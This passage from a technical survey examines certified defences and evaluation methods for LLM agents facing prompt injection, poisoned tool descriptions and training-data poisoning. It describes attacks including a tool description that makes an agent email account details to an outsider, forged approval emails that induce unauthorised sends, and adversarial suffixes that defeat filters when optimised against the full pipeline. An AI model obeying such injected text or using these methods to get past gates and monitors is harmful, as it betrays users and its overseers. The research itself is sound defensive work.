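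$$d_1=_L d_2\;\Longrightarrow\;g(d_1)=_L g(d_2).$$

Changing only the secrets would not change anything public, as long as the agent made the same calls. But secrets can affect which calls the agent makes. An agent that messages a supplier only when a confidential file mentions a merger reveals the merger by sending the message, whatever the message contains. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would rule out most public actions once the agent has read anything secret.

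Their proof also treats the language model as deterministic. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a probabilistic information-flow guarantee with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant, but the guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a run ever finishes.

### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the 97 tasks of AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

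| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75 | 70 | 99 | 93 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37 | 73 | 38 | 20 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59 | 41 | 53 | 48 |

The checks make an ordinary agent fail more tasks. FIDES avoids many of these failures, except in the travel tasks, but it still completes far fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. Some of the remaining failures are intentional. Several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file, and reading the file bars it from making the payment. A stronger model reduces the other failures. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of travel tasks instead of 41. Kolluri and colleagues put the reduction in completion rate on this benchmark at up to 30 per cent for CaMeL and FIDES.

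They also argue that the usual comparison is unfair because a careful operator would require a person to approve an unprotected agent's consequential actions. Under that rule, an ordinary agent using o3-mini completed 24 per cent of tasks without interruption, compared with 50 per cent for FIDES and 59 per cent for their own version, whose planner knows the labels and policies.

In the attack tests, the ordinary agent carried out the attacker's goal 152 times and FIDES never did. With its policy checks switched off, FIDES did so 21 times, so hiding text from the planner was not enough by itself. The labels were unusually well chosen, though, because Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. An operator has no such list of future attacks.

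### Tool descriptions count as trusted

The FIDES threat model treats tool descriptions as trusted, along with the user's messages and the language models. Kolluri and colleagues state that CaMeL makes the same assumption about tools and that poisoned tool descriptions are out of scope for both.

In the booking case, the planner would therefore read the description of TimeBridge Pro as trusted text. If it chose that tool, the call would pass the check because its context and arguments would both be trusted, and the guarantee would hold even though the user would not get a room.

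Labelling the tool descriptions as untrusted would not solve this. In FIDES, the model's response inherits the labels of everything in its prompt, including the list of tools. If one description were labelled U, every call the planner proposed would be too, and the strict rule would block all consequential actions even before the agent had read any email. Neither guarantee covers the choice among third-party tools, because the planner has to read what the third parties wrote in order to choose.

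### Two defences aimed at the descriptions

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses an attack in which one tool's description causes the agent to misuse another tool. In the paper's example, a user wants to transfer money between two accounts. The description of a backup tool, which the task doesn't need, contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address first. The agent does so with a genuine email tool and never calls the backup tool.

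Their defence, Tool-Guard, has a language model check each call before it runs. The call must fit the request and the steps so far, and its arguments must come from the request or earlier results. Tool-Guard withholds the tool descriptions from the checking model. If a call fails this check, Tool-Guard moves that call's tool (here the email tool) to a separate list and queries the planner again, once with each list. The planner can still choose the email tool, but from a prompt that no longer contains the backup tool's description. Shi and colleagues call this isolated planning.

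Tests and informal argument, not a theorem, support Tool-Guard's security. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 10 per cent of tasks without the defence and in none with it. The team then tried adaptive attacks. Descriptions that presented the malicious step as routine verification, or a suspicious account number as legitimate, never succeeded. PAIR, an automated method that rewrites an attack over many rounds, succeeded in 2 per cent of tasks, and a similar method called TAP succeeded in none. These differences are too small to rank the attacks, since the ordinary attack averaged 0.8 per cent over five runs.

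In a further test of Tool-Guard, the team kept the checks but removed the separate lists. Attack success stayed at 2 per cent, but task completion without an attack fell from 72 to 56 per cent. So the separate lists mainly help the agent complete tasks, and the security depends on a language model's judgement of each call. TimeBridge Pro would probably pass the checks, because calling it fits the request and the arguments come from the user. Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent and took 3.7 times as long.

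*TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) targets false descriptions by replacing the publisher's text with a new description written from the tool's source code. The system first extracts the code that the tool can reach. It then removes comments and shortens long names, where a publisher could hide persuasive text, and a language model describes the remaining code. Finally, the system runs the tool on test tasks and deletes claims that fail. A tool with no code behind it, such as TimeBridge Pro, would have nothing to support a claim that it books rooms.

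TrustDesc assumes that a tool's code is available and not malicious. Ye and colleagues argue that attackers rarely put malicious code in tools because malware detection works well, but some attackers do publish such code, as the 84 malicious TanStack packages show. A tool that runs on its publisher's server may also differ from the code the publisher released.

There is also no proof that the generated descriptions are accurate. In tests on 52 tools, they raised task success by 4.3 per cent on average and cost about 1.3 US cents each. Agents still chose tools whose security checks had been removed 41.6 per cent of the time, compared with 14.5 per cent for the most heavily disabled versions.

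The adaptive test put misleading names into the code itself. Over 15 rounds, the attack's success rate varied between 44.7 and 67.4 per cent without rising steadily, which Ye and colleagues interpret as resilience. The lack of a trend shows only that this attacker stopped improving. A success rate of about half would be reassuring only if an honest tool did equally well without the misleading names.

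### Two situations the agent cannot tell apart

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some attacks contain no suspicious instruction for a model to detect. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The agent should pay only if the approval is real, but the email is identical if the sender made it up.

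Their theorem, like Pandey and colleagues' proof, compares two situations in which the agent has the same information but a different action is right. Let p be the probability that the agent pays when it has this information. It then pays wrongly with probability p in the forged case and refuses wrongly with probability 1 − p in the genuine one. Since

$$p+(1-p)=1,$$

at least one of the two error rates is one half or more. Training cannot help with such a pair, because the model receives the same input both times. In that sense, nobody can fully remove prompt injection at the level of the model.

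The paper's title overstates its theorem, which rules out only an agent that is both safe and fully useful on such a pair. A safe agent is still possible, since one that never pays on an unverified approval has p = 0. The theorem also doesn't prove that these pairs exist in every deployment, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. If the agent can check the approval in a trusted record, it can tell the two situations apart.

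Their experiments suggest that current models have trouble with such claims. An automated attacker wrote emails to an assistant that its user had not authorised to send anything, and often included a forged earlier message from that user. Within the allowed attempts, the attacker got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to send an email in 96.7 per cent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 per cent for the original emails. The successful emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3 per cent of cases.

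A guarantee from system design doesn't need the model to resist these emails. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves such a guarantee for agents that follow a fixed plan. The proof compares the real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any secrets that the imaginary agent keeps indistinguishable. Every plan is secure in this sense if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. This holds even if the model obeys every injected instruction it reads and uses any secret in its memory to do so.

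The theorem, which Dongol checked with the Isabelle proof assistant, assumes that each injection causes at most one call, that neither the secrets nor the monitor's responses affect when the model obeys an injection, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Withdrawing the tools too late lets an injected call run first. The agent also can't use a withdrawn tool that it needs later, for instance to answer the email, so authorising actions after a tool has returned data requires another kind of guarantee.

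Human approval can restore a tool, but the risk depends on what the user approves. If the user approves "the next email", an injected call can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact text prevents the call from sending anything else. Even then, an attacker who can see when the message goes out may learn whether a secret matches it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object that isolation also blocks legitimate requests, such as a refund that someone actually approved. Setting p to zero causes this problem, which an operator can reduce by adding ways to verify claims. The system-design argument is strongest when the planner can do its job without reading the untrusted text, as with the emails in the first example. A planner that chooses among strangers' tools has to read their descriptions, and Dongol's theorem does not cover tool poisoning or planner errors. Keeping those descriptions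 from the planner would require someone else to decide beforehand which tools it may use.

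## Guarantees for several steps in a row

Dongol's theorem covers a whole plan, but most certificates for agents cover a single decision, such as one slate, one answer or one payment. An agent that finds a tool, calls it, reads the result and acts on it must get every decision right. Certificates for individual decisions can be combined into a certificate for the whole run only if they are compatible.

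### What one step hands to the next

Two certificates combine only if the second covers every output that the first allows. In the booking case, the rule r + k ≤ N can keep calendar.book_room on the slate, but the slate may also contain five of the attacker's entries, with any text. A selector certificate for two changed words doesn't cover such a slate, so the two proofs together establish nothing about the final choice. The selector would need a certificate for every slate with five hostile entries. Current selectors are far from meeting that requirement. Yeon and colleagues' selector failed more than half of its trials even with a suitable tool forced onto every slate.

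Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, build a safety design around this condition. Under its contract, each layer guarantees a property with a stated probability if its assumption holds, and that property is the next layer's assumption. In their example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the rules before the robot observes anything, and guarantees that the plan names only authorised rooms. The second layer assumes this, checks the plan against the current state of the building, and blocks one visit because of a clinical procedure in the room. This position paper lists estimating the probabilities from real runs as an open problem, because the data from such runs are not independent.

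Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives a numerical version for steps that work with distances. Let mᵢ be the largest change that step i can absorb without a change in its decision, and let gⱼ be the most by which step j can magnify a change. The whole pipeline then tolerates an initial change of

$$B=\min_i\frac{m_i}{\prod_{j<i}g_j}.$$

If three steps can tolerate input changes of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and the first two magnify changes by factors of two and three, then the corresponding limits on the pipeline's input are 0.3, 0.2/2 = 0.1 and 0.3/6 = 0.05. The pipeline therefore tolerates a change of 0.05, the smallest of the three. If a selector switches tools when one word changes, its margin is close to zero, and the pipeline can tolerate almost no change.

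For agent actions, Koomullil instead specifies conditions that must hold before and after each step, and a proof assistant checks that the conditions after one step satisfy those required before the next. In a test with file operations, this method blocked 67 per cent of injected unsafe actions and no harmless ones, while a list of forbidden patterns blocked 28 per cent of the unsafe actions. The proofs were valid, but the declared conditions were incomplete and didn't rule out the other third of the unsafe actions.

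Guarantees for single steps also combine only if earlier steps give the attacker no new options. Suppose that step two fails on 1 per cent of the files it normally receives because it can't handle one rare format. A hostile tool called in step one can return that format every time, which raises the failure rate to 100 per cent. The 1 per cent rate is useful in a chain only if it holds for every history the attacker can bring about. Corruption budgets have the same weakness. A certificate may assume that at most one of three sources is corrupt at each step, but this assumption fails at step two if the agent leaks a password in step one and the attacker uses it to take over a second source.

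### Adding failure rates and multiplying success rates

If these conditions hold, the union bound limits the chance that anything goes wrong. Let Fᵢ be the event that step i fails. Then

$$\Pr(F_1\text{ or }F_2\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }F_n)\;\le\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(F_i).$$

If each of ten steps fails in at most 1 per cent of runs, then at most 10 per cent of runs contain a failure, and all ten steps succeed in at least 90 per cent. This bound holds however the failures are related, because adding the steps' failure rates counts a run more than once when several steps fail in it, so the sum is never smaller than the true share of runs with a failure.

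Multiplying the success rates gives a slightly better figure, 0.99¹⁰ or 90.4 per cent, but this is valid only if the steps fail independently or if the rates are conditional. With Sᵢ for success at step i, the exact formula is

$$\Pr(\text{all succeed})=\Pr(S_1)\,\Pr(S_2\mid S_1)\cdots\Pr(S_n\mid S_1,\dots,S_{n-1}).$$

The rate for step seven therefore has to come from runs in which the first six steps succeeded, with the attacker active throughout. A rate measured for step seven alone on clean inputs is not conditional on the earlier steps succeeding and may not be relevant.

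The table shows how much the assumption matters for ten steps. The last column applies if all the failures fall in the same runs.

| Failure rate of each step | Guaranteed by the union bound | If the steps are independent | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 90.4% | 99% |
| 5% | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| 10% | 0% | 35% | 90% |

The zero in the bottom row is a real possibility. An attacker could plant one document that always works and pick at random which of the ten steps will read it. Every run would then fail, even though each step would fail in only 10 per cent of runs. Multiplying the steps' success rates would instead predict that 35 per cent of runs succeed.

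The chances of error in the tests add up in the same way. If each of ten step rates is tested at 95 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one of the ten bounds is wrong may be as high as 50 per cent. To keep 95 per cent confidence overall, each test needs 99.5 per cent confidence. After 1,000 trials per step without a failure, each step's failure rate is then at most 0.53 per cent. By the union bound, at least 94.7 per cent of runs succeed, with 95 per cent confidence overall.

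An evaluator who can run the whole agent can get a stronger guarantee by counting each complete run as one trial, as Yeon and colleagues do with their ten rounds. A thousand complete runs without a failure raise the guarantee from 94.7 to 99.7 per cent. But a developer can reuse step certificates after rearranging the steps, provided the inputs still fit.

If every step has a worst-case certificate without sampling error, each step's failure probability is zero, so their sum is also zero. The certificates must still satisfy the conditions on inputs and attackers.

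### Certifying a text token by token

Even a single step can contain a long sequence, since a language model writes a tool call one token at a time and each token depends on those before it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* examines this dependence for an attacker who alters training examples. It compares two laboratory instructions, one beginning "Add 2.3g" and the other "Pipette 2.2g". A certificate for the token that separates 2.3 from 2.2 assumes that all earlier tokens are unchanged. If poisoned data can turn "Add" into "Pipette", the text before the number is different and the certificate no longer applies.

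The method divides the training data into shards, trains one model on each and has the models vote on each token. Each example belongs to one shard, so k altered examples can change at most k votes, even if a single altered example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on it. As in RobustRAG, the attacker cannot change the winning token if it leads by more than 2k votes. Every model then receives the winning token before voting on the next one.

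If the models vote after each token, the certificates for single tokens can be combined to cover the sequence. When k altered examples cannot change the first token, every model starts the second vote from the same text as it would have without the attack. The second certificate depends on this, and the same reasoning applies to each later token.

If 20 models vote 20 to 0 on the first token, 16 to 4 on the second and 18 to 2 on the third, these votes are safe against nine, five and seven altered examples respectively, so the sequence is safe against five. The sequence's limit is the lowest limit of any token in it. Length alone doesn't reduce it further, because the attacker chooses the altered examples once and must use the same ones for every token.

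A long text is still likely to contain one close vote. In tests with the small open-weight model OLMo-1B and 20 shards of preference data, the certified part of a response averaged 6.1 tokens against one altered example and 0.5 tokens against nine.

The paper calls this property stability, meaning no token changes. It also certifies validity, meaning the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often easier to guarantee. If the models split 12 to 8 between two tokens, changing two votes produces a tie, but a third token with no votes needs at least seven changed votes to tie for the lead. In the same tests with OLMo-1B, the certified length against a given harmful text was 20.8 tokens for one altered example and 9.2 for nine.

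#### Tool calls from 500 models

For tool calls, the team divided 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 shards of 100. They fine-tuned a copy of a small open-weight model, OLMo-2-1B, on each shard and counted every other valid call as a harmful output. The median certified radius was 249 examples, or 0.5 per cent of the training data. No vote among 500 models can do much better, since changing 250 votes would tie even a unanimous result.

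The paper's radius formula gives the total number of votes at which the harmful call ties, without subtracting the votes that call already has. For a split of 400 to 100, it gives 250, although changing 150 votes is enough for a tie. The median is probably sound, because some of the 150 tools will have received no votes, and the formula is correct for those tools. If the tests used the formula as printed, radii for more divided votes may be too large.

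The ensemble chose the right tool in 67 per cent of cases, compared with 40 per cent for the model without fine-tuning. The certificate therefore protects many wrong calls from change as firmly as the right ones. It also applies only to the fine-tuning data. All 500 models start from the same base model, so an attacker who had poisoned that model's original training could influence every vote.

Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per query, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all in parallel would remove the delay, given enough hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but reduced the median radius to 163 and accuracy to 54 per cent.

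Letting each model write a phrase of several tokens before the vote also saves time, because the models wait for each other less often. But two phrases that differ in one word count as different votes, so the leads tend to shrink as phrases get longer. With phrases of five tokens, the guarantees were similar to those for single tokens.

The paper also certifies whole conversations, counting an attack as successful only if it maintains its change across all the turns. With nine altered examples, this raised the share of OLMo-1B responses whose first token was certified as valid from 55 to 99 per cent. This definition suits a user who asks "Are you sure?" before following advice, but not an agent with access to a bank account, because one wrong call in a hundred can do lasting harm.

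### One wrong label and a small numerical error

After a tool returns a result, the agent must decide whether to act on it. *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies this decision for results that are records of labelled fields and numbers. A program called a gate reads the record and the agent's proposed action, then either allows the action or sends it to a person. The gate doesn't read any free text that came with the result.

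The record may be inaccurate, for example because a cache attached an outdated label or a score changed after the tool computed it. The gate therefore rescales the record's numbers to a common range, and the perturbation set contains every record that differs from the observed one in at most d labels and by a distance of at most ε in the rescaled numbers. Limiting edits makes sense here because the fields have fixed meanings and a program can list the possible labels.

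In the main example, an agent proposes to approve a transaction with a risk score of 0.46. The score is labeled as coming from a credit check, for which the policy allows scores up to 0.60. If it really came from a sanctions screen, the limit would be 0.52. The declared errors are one wrong label and a drift of up to 0.10.

| Error in the record | True score | True limit | Safe to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
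| None | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Score has drifted | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Label is wrong | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

This record passes the checks for wrong labels and numerical drift, so an agent that relied on those checks would approve a transaction that may violate the policy.

Delattre and colleagues' non-composition theorem states that such cases exist: an action can be safe under every permitted change of the numbers and under every permitted change of the labels, yet unsafe when both change. The reason is that each separate check holds the other part of the record fixed. Let q be the loose limit and Δ the difference between the two limits. The separate checks pass and the joint one fails for every score x with

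$$q-\Delta-\varepsilon\;<\;x\;\le\;\min(q-\varepsilon,\;q-\Delta).$$

In the example, these are the scores above 0.42 and up to 0.50. The interval's width is the smaller of Δ and ε, so the interval disappears only if the limits are equal or the numbers are exact. Field-by-field certification of payments avoids the problem because the certifier accepts a field only when one value is possible, whereas here the label and the score can both vary.

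CAGE replaces the separate checks with a joint one. For each label the true record might have, the gate tests whether the action stays safe under the worst numerical drift, and it allows the action only if every test passes. In the example, 0.56 is below 0.60 but above 0.52, so the gate refuses. Any gate that never approves an unsafe action within the declared errors must also refuse here, because a record with both errors would look the same.

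A language model was unreliable at doing the check. A 32-billion-parameter model approved 92 per cent of records that looked safe but could be unsafe given the declared errors. When told exactly which errors to consider, it approved anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on how the same instruction was worded.

### A certified gate can have the wrong policy

CAGE can run the numerical test in three ways. When the policy is available as code with linear limits on the numbers, CAGE-Exact calculates the worst case directly. When there is no such code, CAGE-Lip uses labelled examples to train a neural network whose score cannot change faster than its input. The gate allows an action if the score exceeds ε for every possible label. CAGE-RS applies randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise to a gate that the defender can only query.

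All three methods had a false-allow rate of zero in a benchmark with a known policy, meaning that they approved no action that was unsafe within the declared errors. Applying the exact policy to the observed record alone gave a rate of 30 per cent. The next table shows how many safe actions the methods allowed in that benchmark, and how much ordinary traffic they cleared without human review in other tests. The traffic came from different datasets and policies, so the last column is only a rough comparison.

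| Method | What it certifies | Robustly safe actions allowed | Traffic cleared without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE-Exact | The policy | 100% | 46–57% |
| CAGE-Lip | The learned gate | About 65% | 12–14% |
| CAGE-RS | The smoothed gate | About 2% | 2–9% |

CAGE-RS did poorly in the benchmark partly because it used only 800 noisy samples. With 2,000 samples, it allowed 20 to 24 per cent of robustly safe actions on real card transactions.

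For the two learned methods, the false-allow rates of zero are measurements, and some are based on few cases. In the benchmark, CAGE-Lip's true rate could be as high as 2.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In another test, the gate approved only eight actions, so an observed rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of 32 per cent.

In another test, on card transactions, 8.2 per cent of the actions that CAGE-Lip approved were unsafe within the declared errors. The certificate correctly guaranteed that the network's verdict would stay the same throughout the perturbation set, but some of these stable verdicts were wrong because the network had learned the policy's limits imprecisely.

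The difference is larger when nobody can write the policy down. Delattre and colleagues trained gates on records of which transactions were fraudulent, using an underlying model that was only moderately good at distinguishing fraudulent transactions from legitimate ones. Under attack, an uncertified gate let through about 48 per cent of the fraud, CAGE-Lip 41 per cent and CAGE-RS 4.4 per cent. However, CAGE-RS approved only 40 per cent of legitimate transactions, compared with 72 per cent for CAGE-Lip. Neither certificate establishes that an approved transaction is legitimate.

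It is also unclear how often agents face this problem. French social-housing rules set different income ceilings for different zones, and a check of the observed record alone approved all 1,773 test cases in which the joint check found a gap. But the zone depends on the applicant, not on which tool supplied the record. A search of public registries of MCP servers for numerical limits that depend on the source found none documented among 31 candidates.

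### Errors outside the declared set

The certificate covers only the errors the operator has declared. To choose which errors to declare, Delattre and colleagues injected faults into the software that assembles records. Outdated source labels and mixed-up policies changed exactly one label, and ordinary numerical drift mostly stayed within 0.10. Swapped fields and cache entries that returned the wrong record usually changed the numbers by much more, so the operator has to catch these faults with separate validation.

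Protection falls quickly outside the certified set. With a gate certified for a drift of 0.10, a drift of 0.11 produced false allows in 4.6 per cent of approvals in a finance test and 8.3 per cent in a server-monitoring test. With two wrong labels, the rates were 13 and 30 per cent respectively.

The age of the records also matters. After about ten seconds, scores for the same payment card had drifted by more than 0.10 in one case out of twenty. The system's overall false-allow rate was 1.8 per cent when it accepted records up to a minute old and 7.1 per cent when it accepted records up to 120 days old. The certified rate within the declared errors stayed at zero, so an operator who monitored only that figure would not have noticed the increase.

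A made-up tool result can fall further outside the set. When the made-up numbers were 0.40 away from the true values, the gate approved 28 per cent of the unsafe actions, and at 0.80 it approved all of them. If TimeBridge Pro returned a made-up price for a room, CAGE would check whether the purchase was allowed at roughly that price.

Text can still influence which action the agent proposes. When poisoned tool metadata led the agent to a different source for the same kind of action, the joint check treated this as a wrong label and prevented all the unsafe actions in the test. When it led the agent to a different kind of action, a residual of 0.31 remained. Delattre and colleagues don't define this figure separately, but judging by the comparison beside it, it appears to be the share of cases that still ended in an unsafe action. CAGE certifies whether a proposed action is authorised, but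 an authorised action can still be wrong for the user's request. Delattre and colleagues list tool selection and runs of several steps among the things their certificate doesn't cover.

### Confidence over thousands of decisions

CAGE-RS already uses the union bound within one decision. It allows a 0.1 per cent chance that its statistical bounds are wrong and divides this among the possible labels, so all the bounds hold together with 99.9 per cent confidence. But it draws new samples for each decision, which adds another 0.1 per cent chance of error. After 1,000 decisions, the union bound on the chance of at least one error reaches 100 per cent and guarantees nothing. If the errors were independent and as likely as allowed, the chance would be 63 per cent.

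An error here is a statistical bound that is too high. It doesn't always lead to an unsafe action, but it means the operator can no longer claim that the guarantee covers every approval so far.

The obvious remedy is to set a total failure probability for the whole deployment and divide it by the number of decisions. With a total of 1 per cent and a million decisions, each decision gets one part in 100 million. The gate then needs stronger evidence from the same number of samples. With nine possible labels, 2,000 noisy copies per label and the settings that Delattre and colleagues used, an uncorrected gate can tolerate six unfavourable copies per label, but a gate corrected for a million decisions can't tolerate any.

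In the test, the gate allowed 12 per cent of robustly safe actions without a correction for multiple decisions. With the correction, it allowed 3.5 per cent for a deployment of 1,000 decisions and 0.5 per cent for a million. Assigning more of the total allowed error probability to early decisions helped at first, but the gate then refused nearly all later actions. Drawing 4 to 16 times as many samples raised the share allowed to between 22 and 29 per cent.

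CAGE-Exact and CAGE-Lip use no samples when making a decision, so their certificates don't weaken in this way. CAGE-Lip allowed 57 to 66 per cent of robustly safe actions, however long the deployment lasted. For both methods, though, the risk of undeclared errors still accumulates. At a false-allow rate of 1.8 per cent, an operator can expect about 18 of every 1,000 approvals to be unsafe.

When an evaluator computes a sampling certificate once, before deployment, its 95 per cent confidence applies to a single statement about the failure rate and doesn't decline with use. But the number of failures the certificate allows grows with the number of decisions. A thousand trials without a failure still allow a failure rate of 0.3 per cent, or about 30 failures in 10,000 decisions. To keep the chance of any failure in 10,000 decisions below 1 per cent, the union bound requires a rate of one in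 a million, far lower than a thousand trials can establish.

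## How clean and robust accuracy are measured and reported

Two evaluators can honestly report very different failure rates for the same pipeline, because the rate depends on what each counts as a failure, which runs each includes in the total, and how hard the attacker tried.

### Accuracy at each radius

For a smoothed classifier, evaluators generally follow the procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter used for images. They run the classifier on a small batch of noisy copies of the input to choose an answer, then on a larger, separate batch to find a lower bound on that answer's vote share. The radius formula turns this bound into a certified radius. If the bound is too low to certify any radius, the procedure abstains. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of all test inputs for which the answer is correct and the certified radius is at least r, so it never rises as r grows.

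Papers often report the average radius instead of the full curve of certified accuracy at each radius, as Chen and colleagues do for their detectors. If radii are whole numbers and every wrong or uncertified input counts as zero, the average equals the sum of the certified accuracies at radius one, two, three and so on. Suppose that one classifier has certificates for 60 per cent of inputs at every radius up to three tokens, another has them for 90 per cent up to two tokens, and neither has any at larger radii. Both have an average radius of 1.8. The second has a much higher certified accuracy against an attacker who can change two tokens (90 per cent against 60), but its certified accuracy falls to zero if the attacker can change three, while the first classifier's stays at 60 per cent.

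Chen and colleagues' 99 per cent confidence applies to each request separately, so by the union bound the chance that at least one of their 50 bounds is wrong may be as high as 50 per cent. One wrong bound barely changes the average, but it matters to a user who relies on every certificate.

### Task completion and attack success in AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents in simulated office, banking, travel and chat accounts, and scores them by completed tasks instead of radii. Each test pairs a user task, such as paying a bill, with an injection task, such as sending money to the attacker. The software hides an injection in text that the agent will read and lets the agent work until it stops. A program then checks whether the state of the accounts satisfies the injection task (*AutoPI*, 2026). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses AgentDojo partly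 because this check separates calls that took effect from calls that the model only made up.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, define three rates for such tests. Let Φᵤ be 1 if a run completes the user task and Φₐ be 1 if it completes the injection task. With n clean runs τᵢ and m attacked runs τ′ᵢ, the rates are

$$\text{benign utility}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Phi_u(\tau_i),$$

$$\text{utility under attack}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi_u(\tau'_i),\qquad \text{attack success}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi_a(\tau'_i).$$

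An agent that halts whenever a text looks suspicious can have an attack success rate of zero and still leave the user's task unfinished. A hijacked agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. If utility under attack is 70 per cent and attack success is 20 per cent, the share of runs that were both useful and safe could be anywhere from 50 to 70 per cent. Evaluators can count that share directly, but they can't calculate it from the three standard rates.

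The set of attacked runs also differs between papers. For one of its target models, *AutoPI* draws one random injection task for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead writes one injection for each place where the attacker can put text and counts how many of the user tasks that read it go wrong.

### Scores for choosing and calling a tool

A selection rate is the share of queries for which the selector picks a particular tool, and it should be compared with a baseline. The baseline was 20 per cent in the ToolTweak tests, but it is zero for a tool that the attacker has just added. In the ToolHijacker tests, attack success is the selection rate of the attacker's tool.

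An evaluator can also score the call that follows the choice of tool. In *RoTBench*, Ye, Wu and colleagues (2024) give a point for choosing the right parameters only if the tool is right, and a point for filling them in correctly only if the tool and parameters are both right. They tested GPT-4 and other models on 105 queries, first with ordinary names and then with names randomly misspelt, scrambled or swapped.

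| What the model got right | Ordinary names | Altered names |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 80.0% | 58.1% |
| Tool and parameters | 52.4% | 39.0% |
| Tool, parameters and contents | 40.0% | 30.5% |

All three scores fall because GPT-4 chose the right tool less often when the names were altered. Once it had chosen the right tool, it found the right parameters 65 per cent of the time with ordinary names and 67 per cent with altered ones, and filled them in about equally well in both cases. The test has no attacker, and it accepts only one tool per query, so it would count a second suitable tool as an error.

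### Eight percentages from one set of counts

Suppose an evaluator tests a tool-choosing pipeline on 500 requests. Without an attack, the pipeline picks a suitable tool for 400 requests, picks a wrong one for 50 and refuses the other 50. Four attack programs then each add hostile tools for every request, which gives 2,000 attacked runs. The pipeline picks a suitable tool in 900 of them, the attacker's tool in 400 and another wrong tool in 100, and it refuses in the other 600. The attacker's tool reaches the slate in 1,000 runs.

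| Reported figure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the attacker's tool was not chosen | 1,600 of 2,000 | 80% |
| Suitable tool or refusal | 1,500 of 2,000 | 75% |
| Suitable tool, leaving out refusals | 900 of 1,400 | 64% |
| Suitable tool, all runs | 900 of 2,000 | 45% |
| Requests handled correctly against all four attacks | 120 of 500 | 24% |
| Attack success, all runs | 400 of 2,000 | 20% |
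| Attack success when the attacker's tool reached the slate | 400 of 1,000 | 40% |
| Requests on which at least one attack succeeded | 250 of 500 | 50% |

A developer could call this pipeline 80 per cent robust and a critic could call it 24 per cent robust, and both figures would be correct. The 24 per cent is the pipeline's accuracy under attack, so it is the figure to compare with a certified accuracy.

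Refusals account for much of the difference. A pipeline that refused every request would score 100 per cent in the first two rows. Counting a refusal as correct makes sense when a person will then review the payment, but not when a user only wants a room. Leaving refusals out of the calculation is worse, because a pipeline can then raise its accuracy by refusing its hardest cases.

Real defences show the same trade-off. In Ma and colleagues' tests, two filters that suppressed AgentDojo's standard attack also cut benign utility by a quarter to a half. DRIFT, a defence that restricts tool calls to a plan based on the user's request, lowered benign utility from 70 to 46 per cent with Claude Haiku 4.5. The standard attack succeeded against that model in only 0.3 per cent of cases without any defence, so a near-zero success rate with a defence is no evidence that the defence works.

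### Attacking the whole pipeline

Chen and colleagues measured how much a robustness figure depends on the attack. They tested four deterministic defences: a filter for improbable text and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. Their attack searches for 20 tokens that make the model comply with a harmful request when added to it. They ran it in two ways on 50 AdvBench requests.

Llama-3-8B appeared to resist the attack in 98 to 100 per cent of cases with each of the four defences when the search used only the undefended model. That rate fell to zero for all four when the search ran through the complete defended pipeline with full access to it. Across three small models, the rate fell to zero for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and defence, and to 2 per cent for the other. Chen and colleagues note that the defences may still be useful, since most attackers know less than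 one with full access.

A further experiment with the text filter on Llama-3-8B isolated the effect. With at most 100 search steps, the attack succeeded on 88 per cent of requests when the search optimised against the complete pipeline, and on 8 per cent when it optimised against the model without the filter. With 500 steps against the complete pipeline, it succeeded on 99.3 per cent. A paper could therefore report the same defence as 12, 92 or 0.7 per cent robust. The 8 per cent figure is uncertain because it averages three repetitions that gave 2, 0 and 22 per cent, but all three are far below 88.

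### How randomness can stop an attack from improving

Randomised defences appeared to withstand the same attack on 62 to 88 per cent of requests, probably because the randomness interfered with the search for a stronger attack. The search compares two versions of an attack and keeps the one with the better score, but random changes to the prompt make those scores noisy.

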